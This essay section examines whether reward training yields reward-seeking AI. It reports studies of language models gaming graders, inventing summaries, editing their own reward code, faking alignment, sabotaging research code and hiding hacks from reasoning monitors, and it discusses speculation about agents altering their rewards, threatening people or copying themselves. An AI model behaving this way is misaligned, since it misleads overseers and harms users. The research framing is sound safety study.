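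### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. He expected training by reward to produce few such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward.

One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the parts of the robot's network that are active while it works, which are the parts that recognise rubbish, steer the arm and find the bin. The robot may later discover what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but nothing in its training has made it act in order to get the button pressed. If it already aims to tidy up, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying up.

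One objection is that the robot could think of its task as a way to get reward, and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner answers that if the room has blue walls, the robot could equally think of its task as a way to see blue walls, and he sees no reason to expect one thought more than the other. He also doesn't accept that theorems about reinforcement learning guarantee a reward optimizer. Some of these theorems show that a learner will eventually find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action often enough, and an agent in the real world that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

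Turner's argument applies much less to some other designs. An agent that plans by searching for the actions that will bring the most reward is pursuing reward, as he acknowledges for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined that way. Critics on LessWrong thought he had generalised too far from one family of algorithms. Another suggestion was to stop assuming that a reinforcement-learning agent has a single target, and to distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy does. This is close to Loosemore's distinction. "This system maximises reward" can describe the training well without explaining how the trained system chooses.

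### Selection for reward

Training keeps whatever scores well, so it may eventually produce systems that aim at the score, but Turner thinks the same argument would also support other conclusions, some of them false. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim. And if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

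Pursuing an aim other than reward, such as solving the problem, earns the most reward only while achieving that aim and earning reward go together. Suppose that a grader tests computer programs but sometimes accepts a fake that just prints the expected answers. An honest model that solves 70% of the problems earns an average reward of 0.70. A model that solves the same 70% and passes half of the rest with fakes earns 0.85, so training favours the second model. Training can therefore favour an aim such as "pass the tests" over "solve the problem". It still can't distinguish "pass the tests" from "get reward", because in this training a program earns reward exactly when it passes the tests.

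Turner also assumed that an agent would form its aims before it knew about reward. That may be true of a robot that starts from scratch, and of children, who care about their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But before its reward training begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed pretrained models. He has since accepted that thoughts about reward could occur early in their reward training and be reinforced, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce reward optimizers.

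### Models that game their graders

Language models often find ways to score well that their designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model could see that the grader checked only the format of its answers. Some models invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another, a customer-service model had to send customers a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

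All the leading models gamed the grader at least some of the time in most settings. To isolate the effect of reward, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model gamed the grader more often, by 32% to 170%. Gaming roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings, where much of the reward training had taken place, and rose by 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. Telling models not to exploit the flaw, or giving them a way to abandon the task, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

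This is good evidence that training by reward teaches habits that extend beyond the training tasks, but weaker evidence that the models pursue reward. A model that makes up a summary might be following a habit of always handing in something, trying to look competent, or trying to get points. One of the eight settings comes closer to Turner's definition, because it offers a choice between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one without. But the model only reads about that reward in a multiple-choice question, so its choice may be little evidence of what it would do if it controlled a real reward signal.

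In a more direct test in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that began with easily discovered kinds of gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear, and moved on to more sophisticated and blatant ones. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that calculated their reward, and the models did so in well under 1% of trials. It is worrying that this happened at all after such training, but a system whose main aim was reward should have done it far more often.

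Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, found that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of bad behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reward on real coding tasks from Anthropic. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Sabotaging a study is not an obvious way to get points for a coding problem, so the model seems to have learned something broader than to pursue reward. Someone looking only for reward-seeking could have missed this.

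### What a model writes about its reward

A model's written reasoning may be an unreliable guide to its aims. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring process had access to the model's written thoughts. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

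Reward therefore changed what the model wrote about cheating but did not stop it from cheating. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If attempts that mention a hack score worse than attempts that hack silently, they get a lower advantage, and the policy-gradient step makes them rarer. The same numbers would also result if the model had worked out that it should hide its motives. Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

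Even reasoning that nobody has penalised is hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a case in which Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Taken at face value, this shows concern for its reputation rather than reward, but Argon may have been repeating the sort of thing people write about AI. A model that writes "this will get more reward" could likewise be using a stock phrase for doing well.

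The evidence supports the claim that reward training makes gaming more common, and it is enough to reject the idea that a trained model simply learns the task its designers had in mind. It does not yet show that reward is the main aim of any of these models. To show that, researchers would need to separate reward from everything that usually accompanies it, as Adams and Dickinson separated the rat's lever-pressing from the value of the food.

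### Reinforcement learning that networks learn for themselves

A trained network can also contain a reinforcement-learning process that nobody programmed. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, on many versions of simple choice tasks, such as picking between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. They used an ordinary model-free algorithm to adjust the network's weights. On each trial, the network also received its previous action and reward as inputs.

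Wang and colleagues then fixed the weights, so the original algorithm could no longer teach the network anything. When they gave it a new pair of machines, it still tried both and settled on the better one. It had learned a way of learning from reward that changed its activity but not its connections. Unlike R1-Zero with a new maths problem, this network needed reward to work, but it now used reward only as information, since its weights no longer changed.

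The network's inner learning process also differed from the model-free algorithm that had trained it. In a task designed to tell model-free and model-based learning apart, the network behaved as if it were model-based. But its choices were not enough to determine exactly how it learned, as the Bayesian-looking network of Ji-An and colleagues illustrates.

Can Demircan and colleagues examined the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 70B, as it learned simple reward tasks from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features closely followed the prediction errors of TD learning. When the researchers interfered with them, the model got worse at the tasks and its estimates of value changed. This goes further than a good fit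 to behaviour, because the features correspond to variables in the algorithm and changing them has specific effects. But the model got this ability from learning to predict text, not from being trained on those tasks by reward.

Nested processes like Wang's are common outside AI. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes many systems as a slow outer process shaping a faster inner one, such as evolution shaping animals that learn.

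Given these results, Loosemore is right, as a point of logic, that reinforcement learning in the parts of a system does not give the whole system the same properties. A model-free process produced a network that did not behave in a model-free way, and a text-prediction process produced something like TD learning, so one cannot infer a system's inner algorithm from the algorithm that trained it.

But Loosemore also used the point to suggest that local reinforcement learning hardly matters for the whole, and that does not follow either. Each step in R1-Zero's training made tiny adjustments to individual numbers, and together these changed how long the model reasoned and how often it checked its work. In Wang's network, the outer process made the whole network into a learner that responds to reward. Whether a reward process affects the whole system depends on what it can change and how long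 it runs. Demircan's features, on the other hand, show a local process that helps a language model play a simple game, which is no reason to think that the same features govern everything the model writes.

### The "Era of Experience"

Language models get most of their knowledge from human text. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predicted that a new generation of agents would learn mainly from their own experience, as Sutton thinks animals do. These agents would act in the world for long periods and receive rewards based on measurements such as profits, exam results or energy use.

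Silver and Sutton recognised that an agent pursuing only one such number would be hard to steer. They suggested using a neural network to combine many signals into a reward that depends on what the user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would gradually correct how the network combined the signals.

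Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind, but thinks the plan would produce an agent with no concern for anyone's life. His reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), does not assume that the agent must want reward. In the designs he has in mind, an agent judges its plans by a learned value function. TD learning pulls this function towards the reward, but the two can differ on plans the agent has never tried. Byrnes compares this to an alcoholic whose reward system favours alcohol but whose learned values do not, and who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, to bring the reward system into line with those values. An AI might similarly see good reason to change its own reward function, which might alarm the people who wrote it.

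An agent that did learn to value exactly what the reward measures could be just as bad. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint-shaking machine, or force the user to exercise. Silver suggested in an interview that an agent would adjust its goals if it saw signs of human distress, though he said he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could also get better signals by threatening people or altering them. A clever way to choose among many reward functions does not help if all of them are dangerous.

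He also explains why the good manners of today's language models offer little reassurance about agents that learn from experience. Pretraining makes a model produce the sort of text people write, so it picks up human habits of kindness directly. An agent that learns from experience would only observe those habits. It might see a man queue for ice cream and learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, without gaining any wish to respect the queue.

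Byrnes is persuasive about the reward function. Models already invent summaries when a grader checks only the format, so a fitness agent that gets points for recorded steps could well learn to fake them. His prediction that an agent would kill people when it had the chance also assumes that the agent can make long plans, that it foresees attempts to correct it, and that feedback fails to give it any lasting concern for people before then. Byrnes accepts that, for now, programmers can keep noticing bad behaviour and fixing the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to hide its aims, because updating the agent afterwards is too late if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

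Because Silver and Sutton's proposal is a sketch, it is hard to show that every version would fail, and they have not shown that any version would work. Neither side can settle the question by pointing out that the agent learns by reward. What the agent would want depends on which signals the reward combines, what the value function learns from them, and how the agent behaves when what the value function has learned differs from the reward.

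In the comments under his post, Byrnes was more optimistic about language models. He thought the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model taught to reason by reinforcement learning, was a minor fault that companies would fix very soon, if they had not already. A year later, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues still found specification gaming in every leading model they tested, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.
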